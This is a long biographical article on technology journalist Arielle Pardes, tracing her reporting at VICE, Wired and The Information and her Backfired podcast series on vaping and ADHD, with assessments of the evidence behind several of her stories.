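# Arielle Pardes: career as a technology journalist

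## From VICE to senior writer at Wired

Arielle Pardes is an American journalist who covers technology and the culture of Silicon Valley. She worked at VICE early in her career, wrote for Wired until August 2022, then moved to the technology news site The Information and later co-hosted the podcast Backfired. VICE is a media company known for youth-oriented news and culture coverage, and the Online News Association lists Noisey, Munchies, Motherboard and Waypoint among VICE's digital brands. Wired is a magazine and website about technology, science and their effects on society.

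Pardes has a B.A. from the University of Pennsylvania, where she studied philosophy and gender studies. *Wired senior writer Pardes set to depart* (Ahmed, 2022), a short notice on the business journalism site Talking Biz News, lists three posts she then held at Vice Media: editorial assistant, associate editor and senior editor. *The Information hires Pardes to lead coverage of Silicon Valley people* (Roush, 2022), a short notice on the same site, places the senior editor job in Los Angeles. Neither notice dates the promotions.

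### Reporting for VICE

Pardes wrote very little about technology at VICE. One listing of her VICE articles has twelve pieces published between June 17, 2016 and June 22, 2017, most of them about work, money, drugs, sex or immigration. She asked whether an employer could fire someone for smoking marijuana in a state where it was legal, why millennials were moving back in with their parents, and whether sex addiction exists (the experts she consulted thought it didn't). In February 2017 she wrote about international students affected by President Trump's travel ban, one of whom had put a PhD on hold. For several of the pieces she asked a specialist about an everyday worry, such as a neuroscientist who explained anxiety.

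The clearest exception is VICE's *The Technology Helping Undocumented Immigrants Avoid the Police*, from July 2016, though the technology it covers is plain text messaging. The article describes PaseLaVoz, Spanish for "spread the word", a service that alerted subscribers to police checkpoints in their zip code. Its founder, David Iberkleid, had taught computer literacy to Hispanic adults as a graduate student in North Carolina. He noticed that all of them had cellphones but some had no fast internet connection. In 2011 he set up a text network with about eight channels, including a weather forecast for day laborers and an English word of the day. The channels became too much to manage, so he merged them into one bulletin board, where people sold tamales or looked for a mechanic. Then someone called in to report a license checkpoint in Durham. Iberkleid asked a lawyer whether he could legally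 share the news, sent it out, and immediately saw that people wanted these alerts. By 2016 three operators were covering 20 hours of the day, and he estimated that 1,500 people were signing up daily.

A dozen subscribers gave interviews for the article. Those who used Relaid, the English-language version, mostly talked about traffic, though one man had relied on it to reach his mother quickly after lightning struck her house. Nearly everyone on the Spanish-language service talked about the police. One man in North Carolina had driven for ten years on a valid license without being stopped. When it expired, the state no longer issued licenses to undocumented residents, and the police had since stopped him four or five times. Another subscriber, in Georgia, received a warning about a checkpoint when he was already in the police car. He said an arrest for unlicensed driving cost $9,000.

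Twelve interviews cannot establish how many subscribers were undocumented, and Pardes wrote only that many of the Spanish-language users might be. For context, she cited Domenic Powell of the American Civil Liberties Union, who traced the rise in local policing of immigrants to Secure Communities and 287(g), two federal programs that enlisted local police in immigration enforcement. She also cited figures from the broadcaster KPBS showing that police at checkpoints in Escondido, California, caught one drunk driver for every ten unlicensed ones. The alerts could therefore help some drivers avoid deportation as well as helping others avoid traffic. Pardes openly treated the service as useful and ended the article with the number to call to sign up.

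Her last piece in the VICE listing, *What's the Holdup on the Heroin Vaccine*, appeared on June 22, 2017. Kim Janda, a researcher at the Scripps Research Institute in San Diego, had developed a vaccine that blocked the effects of heroin in rats and monkeys, and Pardes asked why nobody had tried it on people. Such a vaccine contains copies of the drug, which prompt the immune system's T cells and B cells to produce antibodies against it. The antibodies keep the drug in the blood from reaching the brain, so the user feels no high and, the researchers hope, stops taking it. In a 2013 study, vaccinated rats stopped pressing the levers that delivered heroin. The protection lasted about eight months in monkeys.

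Pardes found that the holdup was money. Janda could not start human trials without "investigational new drug" status from the Food and Drug Administration, and he put the cost of the necessary toxicology and dosing studies at $3 million to $5 million. No drug company or private investor had offered to pay, and his two-year grant from the National Institute on Drug Abuse was due to expire that year. Caron Block, whose son was recovering from heroin addiction, had tried to raise the sum from the public in $20 donations. After about three years she had between $35,000 and $40,000. Janda thought stigma kept donations low because people see addiction as a moral failing.

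Janda and Block were also the vaccine's keenest advocates, and Pardes sought out people who doubted it. Thomas Kosten of Baylor College of Medicine called a heroin vaccine "redundant" because doctors could already prescribe Vivitrol, a monthly injection, and pointed out that users would need a separate vaccine for each class of opiate. Pardes disclosed that Kosten himself worked on cocaine and nicotine vaccines. Tracey Helton, a writer in recovery from addiction, feared that users who could no longer get high on heroin would try something else. Gary Matyas, who was developing another heroin vaccine at the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research, conceded that patients would still need treatment for cravings, though he expected the vaccine to prevent accidental overdoses.

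These objections weaken the stigma explanation more than Pardes acknowledged. If Kosten was right, funders had a scientific reason to withhold money, whatever they thought of addicts. Pardes included the skeptics' views but sided with the families. She ended with the small public donations that had paid for polio research, and with the parents of a pharmacy student who had died after a relapse.

Pardes also wrote at least two articles for the online publication MEL Magazine, neither of them dated on her author page there. One is about a "breakup economy" in which people pay someone else to help win back an ex. The other is about the Museum of Endangered Sounds, which preserves noises such as those of an old Nokia phone. Both cover odd things people do with and around consumer technology, which makes them closer to her later Wired work than most of the VICE articles listed.

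### The move to Wired

Pardes joined Wired in 2017, probably early in the year. In the farewell message that Ahmed quoted in late August 2022, she counted "5 ½ years" at the magazine, which puts her start around the end of February 2017. She also thanked Nick Thompson for bringing her in, which fits that date because Nieman Lab's *With truth and science under attack* (2017) introduced him as Wired's new editor on February 24 of that year.

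The VICE bylines fit less neatly. The listing shows no new article for almost four months after February 15, then two in June, the heroin report and a profile of a bankruptcy lawyer who gives away $2 bills. VICE was therefore still publishing new work by Pardes three to four months after the start date that her own count implies. Rounding does not quite remove the overlap, because the last VICE article appeared a little under five years and three months before her final week at Wired. Wired was certainly publishing her by September 27, 2017, when her article on selfie museums came out.

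Her first known title at Wired was senior associate editor of technology and culture, which is how a radio program introduced her in December 2017. By February 2020 she was a senior writer, and she kept that post until she left.

### Selfie museums

The September 2017 article "Selfie Factories: The Rise of the Made-for-Instagram Museum" covered ticketed attractions made up of colorful sets for visitors to pose in. The best known was the Museum of Ice Cream, which opened in New York in 2016. Another, the Color Factory in San Francisco, had a pit of 207,000 yellow plastic balls.

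Pardes gave her view of these spaces that December on the public radio program Here & Now, in an interview that ran online as Michigan Public's *'I Came, I Saw, I Selfied'* (2017). She argued that an artist would ordinarily begin with an idea and a critique of something, but the makers of these spaces could "go straight to the selfie" by building a place whose main purpose was to be copied online. She understood the appeal of stepping inside a work and becoming part of it, rather than looking at a picture on a wall. But she also said some curators worried that people who come for a good photograph may stop thinking critically about what they are looking at, and she thought commercial sponsorship changed the meaning of the art. Thirty sponsors had paid to put their brands in the New York Museum of Ice Cream, including the dating app Tinder, which had a section called "Tinderland". She added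 that restaurants and shops were redesigning their interiors in similar ways.

Roush wrote in 2022 that Pardes "was the first to describe" selfie museums, but the claim comes from a hiring notice, and writers of such notices seldom check carefully whether someone else was first. There is good independent evidence that the article was widely read. Seven weeks after it was published, *How To Enjoy Art In An Age Of Selfies* (The Federalist, 2017) called it "well-researched" and assumed that readers had probably seen it. A post on a Tufts University site used it to discuss whether designing for Instagram could be a sound strategy for museums or would weaken visitors' engagement with the objects.

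There are also signs that her vocabulary caught on. In *The rise of selfie museums*, Anderton (2017) told KCRW listeners in Los Angeles that the "selfie factory" had taken over the city, and wrote of "made-for-Instagram" museums. Anderton put both phrases, which appear in the Wired headline, in quotation marks, and KCRW referred its audience to the Wired article.

Pardes's article was widely read in the autumn of 2017, but only Roush's word supports the claim that she was first to the subject. 29Rooms, an early example of the type, had opened in New York in 2015. In 2016 JiaJia Fei, director of digital at the Jewish Museum in New York, gave a TED talk called "Art in the Age of Instagram". Fei's examples were works by established artists, such as Yayoi Kusama's mirrored rooms and James Turrell's light installations, which had taken on a new meaning once visitors began to post them. Pardes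 was writing about places with no earlier history as art, so the talk doesn't prove that she wasn't first, but it does show that the subject was being discussed at least nine months before her article. She was early, and she probably did more than most to give the phenomenon a name.

### Chatbots and robots

In January 2018 Pardes wrote about emotional chatbots, an early form of what people now call AI companions, which are chatbots or robots built for conversation and attachment instead of tasks. Replika, which became one of the best-known apps of this kind, had come out only in November 2017, and writers on Replika still cite her article for the launch. Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had previously worked on a chatbot that recommended restaurants. Kuyda says the idea for Replika came after a friend died in 2015 and she turned the friend's text messages into a chatbot.

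For another Wired article, on robotic companions, Pardes interviewed Kate Darling, who studies the ethics of robotics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, about whether people's emotional attachment to such machines should cause concern. In the sentence that MIT News quoted, Pardes reported Darling's view that "it's human nature to feel those bonds with machines that mimic emotion". If Darling is right, the attachment does not depend on whether the machine has any feelings, and better imitations of emotion should produce more attachment.

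The imitations have improved a great deal. Companion services now run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. On Character.ai, which opened a public test version in September 2022, users create characters and publish them for others to talk to.

Pardes returned to robots in January 2019, when she and her colleague Matt Simon wrote about Scout, a six-wheeled delivery robot that Amazon was testing in Snohomish County, Washington. On Wired's podcast, they discussed it as a social problem as much as an engineering one, since a robot on a sidewalk has to deal with pedestrians, dogs and, hardest of all, children. In 2015, researchers in Osaka let a robot roam a shopping center, and groups of children harassed it until the researchers wrote an algorithm that helped it get away.

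### Gadget Lab

Pardes co-hosted *Gadget Lab*, WIRED's weekly podcast about devices, apps and services. It is unclear when she started, but it was before April 20, 2018. According to that week's episode listing on Chartable, a podcast directory, Lauren Goode was the newcomer and wanted to get to know "Mike and Arielle" better. Mike was Michael Calore, the third host. A week later, Goode and Pardes compared two generations of Snapchat's camera glasses at a theme park.

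Pardes had stopped hosting the podcast by February 28, 2020, when she returned as a guest, described as "senior writer and former show host". The episode notes name her regularly through 2019, up to the year-end program of December 20, but do not mention her in the episode of January 3, 2020. Wired later relaunched the podcast under a new title, and the 2019 episodes are now in the feed of Wired's *Uncanny Valley*.

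A typical episode covered the week's technology news, featured a guest or a Wired colleague, and closed with a recommendation from each host. Pardes's recommendations included Malcolm Harris's book *Kids These Days*, about the making of millennials, and a cover of Toto's "Africa" on a rubber chicken. Episodes also included original reporting. In a January 2019 episode about the CES electronics show, she interviewed Jen Wong, Reddit's chief operating officer, about how the company planned to make money from its users.

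### Later Wired work and departure

The episode notes also record what Pardes was writing at the time. In October 2019 she covered Threads, then a new app from Instagram, and in November she covered Facebook's decision to put its name more prominently on the other apps it owned. The November notes also link to a conversation between Pardes and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. She returned to the show in February 2020 to discuss an article on how Silicon Valley had spoiled work culture, in an episode titled "There's No Such Thing as a Free Lunch". Two weeks later, as offices and universities were closing because of Covid-19, the hosts recommended her article on the ethics of ordering food during a pandemic.

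That last piece fits one of three subjects that Roush singled out in 2022, the lives of Silicon Valley's service workers during the pandemic. The other two were the migration of technology companies and their people to Miami, and a new group of venture capitalists from Generation Z. All three concern how people in and around the technology industry live and work. In her farewell message, Pardes described her beat as "the Silicon Valley zeitgeist". Roush credited her with two cover stories and nearly a dozen long features for the magazine, and with breaking news about Instagram, Reddit and Twitter. The totals come only from the hiring notice, but the podcast notes do show her reporting on Instagram and Reddit in 2019.

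She posted that message on Twitter in her last week at Wired, and Ahmed reported it on August 29, 2022. Besides Thompson, she thanked four editors, including Calore, who had co-hosted the podcast with her, and Tom Simonite, who had been a guest on it. Ten days later Roush reported that The Information had hired her.

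## Reporting on Silicon Valley for The Information

Pardes wrote for the Weekend section of The Information, a subscription news site about technology and business. The Information has advertised the section's newsletter as covering "what happens when Silicon Valley logs off". Her job was to lead coverage of Silicon Valley people and culture, which was close to the beat she had described at Wired.

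Roush reported on September 8, 2022, that The Information had hired Pardes. Less than nine months later, on May 26, Roush reported in *Pardes departs The Information for a new opportunity* (2023) that she was leaving. The notice does not name the opportunity and otherwise repeats the hiring notice almost word for word.

The Information's staff page still listed Pardes as a reporter in a copy stored on July 25, 2026, more than three years after her reported departure. Because the page comes from the employer, it is good evidence that she held the job and of what she covered and wrote, but it doesn't show that she still works there. Publishers often leave such pages up as an archive of a writer's articles, and they don't have to correct the job title.

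Pardes's profile of Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora, appeared in The Information's profile series The 1:1 on June 3, 2023, eight days after the departure notice. The dates are consistent because she had interviewed him weeks earlier and the notice said only that she was leaving. The series archive continues to January 2024 and contains nothing further by her.

The Information's staff page for Pardes lists 26 items, assuming every page of the list before the last holds five. That is about three a month, several of them written with colleagues. According to the list, the earliest item, written with Paris Martineau, features the heads of media companies discussing a slowdown and TikTok. Only the first few paragraphs of most articles are free to read, and they show what Pardes set out to ask but seldom what she concluded.

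### Layoffs and a bank failure

Pardes joined The Information during a downturn in the tech industry. Late in 2022, she and Annie Goldsmith wrote about technology companies cutting back their once-famous holiday parties. Nearly 250,000 tech workers had lost their jobs in a year when she wrote "Tales from the Shredder" in early 2023 to find out where they had gone.

The article, in The Information, opens with Pakin Wirojwatanakul, who arrived at the San Francisco office of the financial technology startup Plaid one Wednesday in December and was told by the security guard to go home. A friend texted to ask whether he was safe. He then opened his email and learned that Plaid was cutting his job and 260 others, about a fifth of the company. A strategist at Slack found out on vacation, from a colleague's condolences. A Google engineer found the news in his spam folder, because Gmail had flagged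 the message from Google's human resources department as suspicious.

Pardes spoke to more than 30 people who had lost their jobs, from entry-level employees to veterans of earlier busts. Most felt the loss as either a personal trauma or a liberation. Severance averaged four months of base pay, and in rare cases reached a full year's salary, which gave them some money to live on while they decided what to do. She concluded from their plans that a wider shift was under way, which she called the "Great Re-Sorting". People were leaving large companies for young startups or other industries, she wrote, and the tech industry's modest gains in diversity were in danger of reversal.

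Thirty interviews can show that some workers were making these moves, but not how many of the 250,000 were. The warning about diversity would need support from figures on who lost jobs and who found new ones, and the part of the article that is free to read includes none.

Silicon Valley Bank, which held the deposits of many startups, collapsed in March 2023. Pardes was one of six reporters who put together an oral history of the collapse for The Information within about a week. They interviewed two dozen people, including founders who banked there, an employee of the bank, and chief executives of financial technology companies that profited from the upheaval.

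According to the introduction, rumors began on a Wednesday and panic spread through group texts and Twitter on Thursday. The bank failed on Friday, and by Sunday the government had done enough to reassure customers. The reporters made one pointed judgment, that venture capitalists had "acted as both arsonists and firefighters". The interviewees' accounts, which make up the body of the article, are available only to subscribers. Because the article has six bylines, it is unclear which interviews Pardes conducted or which sentences she wrote.

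### Founders and their habits

Founders are the most common subjects of Pardes's listed articles, and several pieces are about how they and their employees look after themselves. In the autumn of 2022 she wrote for The Information about a martial arts scene in Silicon Valley and about the smart mattresses, pillows and gummies tech workers used to sleep. She later wrote about executive coaching with horses. She also profiled the co-founders of Eight Sleep, which sells one of those mattresses, and spent a day in the desert with Mike Cessario, whose company Liquid Death sells canned water.

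Other profiles focused more on careers. Pardes wrote in The Information that Alexander Gallego, who had built a data-processing company, approached his first startup in 2014 with the determination he had used to learn English as a teenager. In the spring of 2023 she profiled Marissa Mayer, an early star at Google and later chief executive of Yahoo. In its summary, The Information asked whether Mayer could step out of her own shadow with a new startup, Sunshine.

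She also profiled people who weren't founders. In February 2023 she walked around Palo Alto with Malcolm Harris, whose book on millennials she had once recommended on *Gadget Lab*, and described a town full of ghosts, including Stanford University's founders, Leland and Jane Stanford. "The Rise of the Not-Home Not-Office" opens with Jamie Snedden, who had moved from London to San Francisco in late 2021 and realized he didn't know how to make friends.

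### Women at work and political donations

In one of her first articles for the site, Pardes asked whether hybrid work was widening the gap between men and women in technology. The article, published on October 7, 2022 in The Information's *women in tech* series, begins at Okta, a company that makes identity software. Okta had given its employees a presentation on burnout, with a 43-question inventory to assess their own risk of a breakdown. Amanda Giannelli, an engineer there, already knew that she was worn out. The free portion of the article ends there. Her exhaustion is a reason to ask the question, but answering it would require comparing men with women, or people who go to the office with people who work from home.

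Pardes and Shane Burke analyzed political donations by employees of Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta for The Information's *Follow the Money* series. In the article, published on October 21, 2022, shortly before the midterm elections, they reported that Republican candidates and political action committees had received 15% of the donations in that election cycle, up from 5% in 2020 and 8% in 2018.

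The Republican share had nearly doubled since 2018, the previous midterm and the fairest comparison, but it was still less than a sixth of the total. The article's subheading called the donors "overwhelmingly liberal". Its headline described a "growing embrace of conservatives" in Silicon Valley, but the percentages alone don't establish that anyone had changed sides, since the Republican share would also rise if Democratic donors gave less.

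### Generative AI

Pardes wrote about emotional chatbots at Wired in 2018. Her AI articles for The Information covered generative AI (software that produces text, images or other media on request) and the people trying to make a living from it.

The first, "Meet the AInfluencers", came out on October 29, 2022 in The Information's *Generating Clout* series, about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Pardes and Goldsmith asked what creative people were doing with tools that could compete with them, and picked 14 creators who had been among the first to experiment. According to the headline, the 14 have big followings. The list is behind a paywall, so the free part of the article has no names or follower counts.

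The two writers found the results "often dazzling" and were certain that AI would play some part in creative work from then on, but wrote that people had only begun to see how the tools would change film, literature, art and architecture. Their forecast leaves open whether artists will be better off for using AI.

Pardes and Goldsmith wrote that creative workers now competed with software such as OpenAI's image generator Dall-E and a text generator made by Jasper, a company in Austin, Texas. Two months later Pardes was in Austin to find out whether Jasper could survive a competitor.

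Jasper sold a program that wrote marketing copy with GPT-3, a language model it paid OpenAI to use. Two of its founders, Dave Rogenmoser and Chris Hull, had spent eight years on failed businesses before discovering GPT-3 in late 2020, according to Cromwell in *Hay Bales, Head Starts, and Hard Calls*, an admiring history published by the software company HubSpot. They took $44,000 in advance orders at one webinar for a product that did not exist yet, and passed 100,000 paying customers within a year. By late 2022 Jasper was worth $1.5 billion, which made it a "unicorn", a startup valued at more than $1 billion. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free product that worked a lot like Jasper's main one.

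Pardes's article "The Best Little Unicorn in Texas" ran in a holiday edition that December. In the newsletter for that edition, The Information described Rogenmoser, Jasper's chief executive, as having gone from presumptive winner to defending his turf within days.

The article opens with a video call between Rogenmoser and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Rogenmoser had seen the announcement of ChatGPT in a Slack channel that the two companies shared, and he asked Altman what else was coming. By Rogenmoser's account, Altman had not expected ChatGPT to become so popular and saw it more as an improved interface than as a technological revolution. Altman told him it would not stay free forever and added, "We're not trying to go and compete with our partners."

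The promise to charge was believable, because Pardes reported that each query cost OpenAI a few cents and that ChatGPT had gained more than a million users within days. If a million people each asked five questions a day at two cents a question, the bill would be $100,000 a day. The promise not to compete was less reassuring, because it reached readers through Rogenmoser, who had good reason to want his customers to believe it. Whatever OpenAI intended, those customers could also now get similar text for free. The free portion of the article ends with Altman's reassurance, before the visit to the company. Pardes gives no opinion of her own in that portion, apart from likening ChatGPT to a magic trick.

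Rogenmoser was right to worry. OpenAI introduced a paid plan in February 2023 but kept a free version. Jasper's valuation later fell by $300 million, according to Turing Post's *Jasper AI*. By July 2026, the company had shifted its focus to workflows for large businesses, according to Sacra's *ChatGPT commoditized AI copy tools*.

In "Boom Times in San Francisco's AI Underground", which The Information published on March 17, 2023, Pardes looked at the wider AI scene. Silicon Valley Bank had failed a week earlier and a storm was drenching Northern California, and she wondered whether anyone would still come to an AI party, a meet-up named after LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models. The venture capital firm Maverick Ventures was hosting it at its offices in a former army hospital in the Presidio.

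Pardes found at least 200 people crammed into three conference rooms to watch developers show their latest work, with more watching on Zoom. OpenAI had released GPT-4 the day before, and every conversation came back to it. She asked Jéssica Leão, who works on AI investments at Maverick, whether the banking crisis had slowed things down. "It's been full steam ahead," Leão told her. The free portion of the article ends with that quotation.

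The turnout shows that people were excited, but not whether investors were still putting in money. For that, the paragraphs outside the paywall rely on Leão, whose firm was hosting the party. Pardes called the mood "euphoric" and described a "fever" in the city, but did not say whether she thought the excitement was justified. The subheading also mentions a new generation of transplants, a new "it" company and a disputed nickname, all of which are behind the paywall. The boom was still going about eleven weeks later, when Steinberg, in *Live from SF, It’s Tech Week*, joked that AI companies were "setting up shop on every avenue".

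The June 2023 profile of D'Angelo is the one article in which Pardes commented on a warning about AI. D'Angelo told her that he saw more upside than downside in the technology. A few weeks later, he and 350 others in the industry released a one-line statement warning that AI could cause human extinction. In the profile's opening lines, which are free to read at The Information, Pardes called the statement "bizarre." She did not explain there whether she objected to the claim itself, its brevity, or the fact that people building AI had signed it, so those lines do not establish what she thought about the risk.

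## Co-hosting the Backfired podcasts

After leaving The Information, Pardes co-hosted *Backfired*, a documentary podcast about solutions that create new problems. Her co-host was Leon Neyfakh, a former reporter for Slate and The Boston Globe who co-created the podcast *Slow Burn* and started Prologue Projects, the New York company that made the show. Audible, Amazon's audiobook and podcast service, released one series, *The Vaping Wars*, on June 20, 2024, and a second, *Attention Deficit*, that autumn.

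The podcast was probably the unnamed "new opportunity" in Roush's May 2023 notice of Pardes's departure. The design podcast 99% Invisible also ran the first episode in full, as *Backfired*. In it, Neyfakh says he and Pardes had spent the past year on the story, so they must have started around the middle of 2023.

Pardes narrated, reported and produced the podcasts. Audible lists her as one of four producers of Neyfakh's *Backfired: The Vaping Wars* (2024), but the credits read aloud at the end of the first episode name only the two producers who weren't hosts. She interviews several former insiders in that episode. Audible lists both hosts as producers of the second series. The credits list Kim Gittleson, who edited the first series, as the show's co-creator.

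### The Vaping Wars

The first series has nine episodes and runs about seven hours. Its central question is whether e-cigarettes could have solved the problem of smoking or were bound to addict a new generation to nicotine. Most of the story is about Juul, the e-cigarette that became a craze after its launch in 2015, and the illegal products that followed.

Juul's founders, James Monsees and Adam Bowen, were both smokers when they met in 2003 in a Stanford master's program that mixed art, engineering and industrial design. For their thesis, they designed a device to heat tobacco without burning it, since burning produces the tar that leads to lung cancer. R.J. Reynolds and Philip Morris had already tried the idea and failed, as Monsees and Bowen learned from internal files that a legal settlement had required the tobacco companies to release.

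Pardes narrates most of the company's early years, when its product was the Ploom (the transcript spells it "Plume"). She interviewed the first employee, Kurt Sonderegger. When he arrived in 2007, the office had no desks, so he went to Home Depot for supplies to make some. The first Ploom, launched in late 2009, used a butane flame and often didn't work. Sonderegger couldn't get Bowen to accept this, so he took Bowen around the head shops. At one, the shopkeeper failed to fill the device with butane, got a shock when he tried to start it, and hurt his lip when the mouthpiece fell off.

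By December 2010 the founders were arguing about what they were making. Bowen wanted to get nicotine deep into the lungs, which he wrote in an email would "literally keep smokers coming back for more". Monsees replied that he wasn't sure he was on board if that was the purpose. They compromised by fixing the device while researching nicotine delivery. They paid for this work by taking millions of dollars from Japan Tobacco, the kind of company they had set out to displace, and by selling the Pax, a vaporizer that people mostly used for cannabis.

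The solution to the nicotine problem came from the tobacco files. In the 1980s, scientists at R.J. Reynolds had found that nicotine combined with an acid forms a salt that people can inhale at high concentrations without the usual unpleasantness. The founders hired a chemist, Chenyue Xing, who mixed liquids and tested them on colleagues, recording their heart rates and whether they felt a buzz. She and Bowen applied for a patent in October 2014. The new liquid raised users' heart rates higher and faster than a cigarette did, and the hosts infer that it could be more addictive. A faster heart rate shows only that the nicotine is arriving quickly, but Sonderegger's experience supports their inference. He gave a Juul to a friend who smoked heavily. The friend quit cigarettes and then said he felt addicted again.

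Xing didn't respond to the hosts' request to talk, so they used a 2019 Bloomberg interview. Pardes met Josh Morenstein, who designed the Juul's shape after putting the USB stick on his keychain to his lips. He showed her an early prototype and said he thought his firm had made $16,000 from the job.

Much of this is a start-up story of the kind Pardes had covered for years, with impatient investors, a failed launch and a side product that kept the company alive. She made the connection herself in a WNYC radio interview, *The Vape Debates*, on the day the series came out. She said she had spent most of her career covering the biggest technology companies and was drawn to Juul as "an Icarus that flew too close to the sun". Juul had once been worth $38 billion, about as much as Ford. The first episode doesn't mention any of her earlier articles, so she brought experience, and perhaps an interest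 in founders, rather than material from her earlier reporting.

### From Juul to disposables

Pardes and Neyfakh first planned a podcast about Juul alone, but widened it when they saw what had replaced Juul. The second half covers disposable vapes, which come in flavors such as watermelon ice and which the government has not checked. Pardes told WNYC that officials, parents and teachers had focused so much on Juul that they "left the door wide open" to products that were in some ways much scarier.

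Neyfakh explained that the Trump administration's early 2020 restrictions on flavored vapes covered devices with replaceable cartridges, such as the Juul, but not disposable devices. He suspected that Trump's advisers wanted to soften the ban for former smokers who might vote on this one issue.

The loophole explains well why flavored vapes became disposable, but it's less clear that a better rule would have kept them out. Pardes herself says the vast majority of vapes on American shelves in 2024 were illegal, so weak enforcement may have mattered as much as the fixation on one company.

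### What the hosts concluded about vaping

Pardes opposed vaping before she began reporting on it. She hadn't grown up around smokers, and in 2019 she voted to ban the sale of nicotine vapes in San Francisco because they "just seemed obviously bad". Her reporting partly changed her mind. She told WNYC that she had found a convincing case for harm reduction, the public health approach of replacing a dangerous habit with a less dangerous one, and said that switching to vaping "is a net positive" for a smoker.

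Her main evidence was a review by Cochrane, an organization that pools medical research, covering more than 80 studies. The review deals mainly with whether e-cigarettes help people stop smoking, so it supports only part of the case. Pardes conceded that nobody knows what vaping does to the body over the long term. She cited a physician in the series who called the choice "the devil you know versus the devil you don't."

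The hosts also ran a small test. They bought five disposable vapes at a shop in Los Angeles and took them to a laboratory, where a machine imitated a person inhaling. The vapor contained traces of formaldehyde and acetaldehyde, both carcinogens. Pardes stressed on the radio that the amounts were very small and that she didn't want to alarm anyone, but said that heating chemicals exposes the lungs to things that fresh air wouldn't. Neyfakh was less troubled, since the formaldehyde was far below the limit that the federal workplace safety agency considers safe. Five devices from one shop are too few to show how safe thousands of unregulated brands are, but the result gives little support to the idea that disposables are much scarier than Juul, at least for these two chemicals.

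The hardest question was how to weigh the interests of smokers against those of young people who had never smoked. Scott Gottlieb, who ran the Food and Drug Administration from 2017 to 2019, told the hosts that he would not accept addicting a new generation to save some smokers. Pardes said the agency still thought this way. But she also told a caller that it had authorized 23 e-cigarettes, all tobacco-flavored, because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks. The agency was evidently willing to risk some youth addiction to help smokers when it thought a product was unlikely to attract teenagers.

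Pardes did not say how she would strike the balance. Neyfakh spoke more personally. His father died of lung cancer at 47, and Neyfakh had switched from cigarettes to the Juul and become more addicted to nicotine than before. He thought the Juul might have saved his father had it existed earlier, but also that people who don't smoke shouldn't vape, and that smokers would do better to quit some other way if they can.

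Neyfakh sat for four hours with Monsees, who had not spoken publicly about Juul since leaving the company. Afterward, Neyfakh said he believed that Monsees had wanted to make money but had also meant to help smokers quit. Monsees blamed the company's fall partly on people who were too quick to find "a new enemy".

### Reviews of the first series

Critics mostly liked *The Vaping Wars*. McCartney, reviewing it for the Spectator in *How we became addicted to vaping* (2024), called the hosts "informative and genial" and said they covered a complicated history without becoming dull. But their picture of a seemingly unstoppable industry made her more anxious than they seemed to be. She objected in particular to the ending, in which a medical expert "equably" weighs the known harm of cigarettes against the unknown harm of vapes, while studies were raising growing concern about developing brains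 and lungs.

McCartney named none of those studies, so the objection is hard to assess. She was right about the tone, though. Pardes was just as calm on the radio, where she repeated the physician's line that bothered McCartney. Neither host seems to have replied to the review.

Miranda Sawyer of The Guardian found the series "quite scary" and "enraging", according to an extract in Great Pods' *Backfired*, and struggled to find a likable person in it. The panel of the podcast Crime Writers On was unanimously positive. Great Pods gives the series five out of five, but it also scored McCartney's review as a five, so the rating is of little use for gauging criticism. One Audible listener wanted more on the environmental harm of disposable vapes.

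The series premiered at the Tribeca festival. NPR's Planet Money also made an episode with the *Backfired* team. Neyfakh hosted that episode without Pardes.

### Attention Deficit

The second series, about five and a half hours long, covers attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and the stimulants prescribed for it, such as Ritalin and Adderall. Pardes and Neyfakh set out to explain why many more Americans take these drugs than a few years ago. According to Neyfakh's *Backfired: Attention Deficit* (2024) on Audible, more than 10% of American children have an ADHD diagnosis, and prescriptions for adults in their 30s nearly tripled between 2012 and 2021, to 15.3 million. The number of patients is smaller, because someone who fills a prescription every month accounts for twelve a year.

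Pardes discussed the series on October 15, 2024, in WNYC's *A History of ADHD and its Treatment*. For two years, a shortage of ADHD medication had made it hard for patients to fill prescriptions reliably. She said the supply-side reasons were complex, and that she and Neyfakh had used the shortage as an opportunity to look at demand.

Pardes and her co-host asked everyone they interviewed what ADHD is and how to tell if someone has it. One answer began, "Oh, golly." Pardes thought the experts struggled because the diagnosis is subjective. Psychiatry's standard manual lists symptoms such as forgetfulness and fidgeting, which everybody has to some degree, so a doctor has to decide how much is too much. She described the season as a story of people fighting over where to draw that line.

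Stimulants were in use before the diagnosis existed. In the 1950s, Pardes said, doctors used them for a range of purposes, including clearing blocked noses. Researchers working mostly with boys in group homes and foster homes then found that the pills calmed disruptive behavior. Many people thought this miraculous, but by the 1960s others were asking whether it was medicine or drugging children to make them easier for adults to live with. Pardes said the argument had come back every decade since.

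Ross Young, one of the people in the series, was a schoolboy in the 1960s. He remembers standing alone at the window of a dark classroom, watching the other children at recess. His school pressed his reluctant parents to medicate him, and the family eventually moved to another state. The story can be used to criticize the school for that pressure, or to show how harshly teachers could treat a restless child who wasn't medicated, which is the lesson Neyfakh drew on the radio.

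Pardes was most critical of the idea that medication is enough. She told WNYC that a major study in the 1990s had seemed to show that drugs were the best treatment, that the media "had a field day", and that the study "later got debunked" when combining drugs with behavioral therapy proved much better. She didn't name the study, but it was almost certainly the Multimodal Treatment Study of Children with ADHD, which reported its first results in 1999. If so, "debunked" is too strong. Medication beat behavioral therapy at first, and adding therapy to it made little difference to the core symptoms, but medication's advantage had disappeared three years after the trial began. That is a good reason to doubt that drugs alone are a lasting answer, which was Pardes's larger point, but it doesn't show that the combination works much better.

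The hosts gave different reasons for the rise in diagnoses. Pardes focused on the environment, saying that close to a million Americans had received a first diagnosis since the pandemic and that a life of information overload and weaker social ties could produce the same symptoms. She called this explanation debated but logical. Neyfakh put more weight on stigma fading over the previous 10 to 20 years and on TikTok videos that persuade viewers they have the disorder. His account fits the prescription figures better, because they start in 2012, eight years before the pandemic.

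Both hosts treated ADHD as a real disorder. Pardes called it one of the most treatable psychiatric disorders and described the medication as "in a sense" miraculous. Neyfakh, who said he had abused stimulants in college, worried about people who take them to get more work done. He argued that these people use up scarce supplies and make others less willing to believe patients who need the drugs. One caller to the program had taken pills as a child after a doctor asked him hardly any questions, and later managed without them. Another, diagnosed at 33, said medication had made her a better mother.

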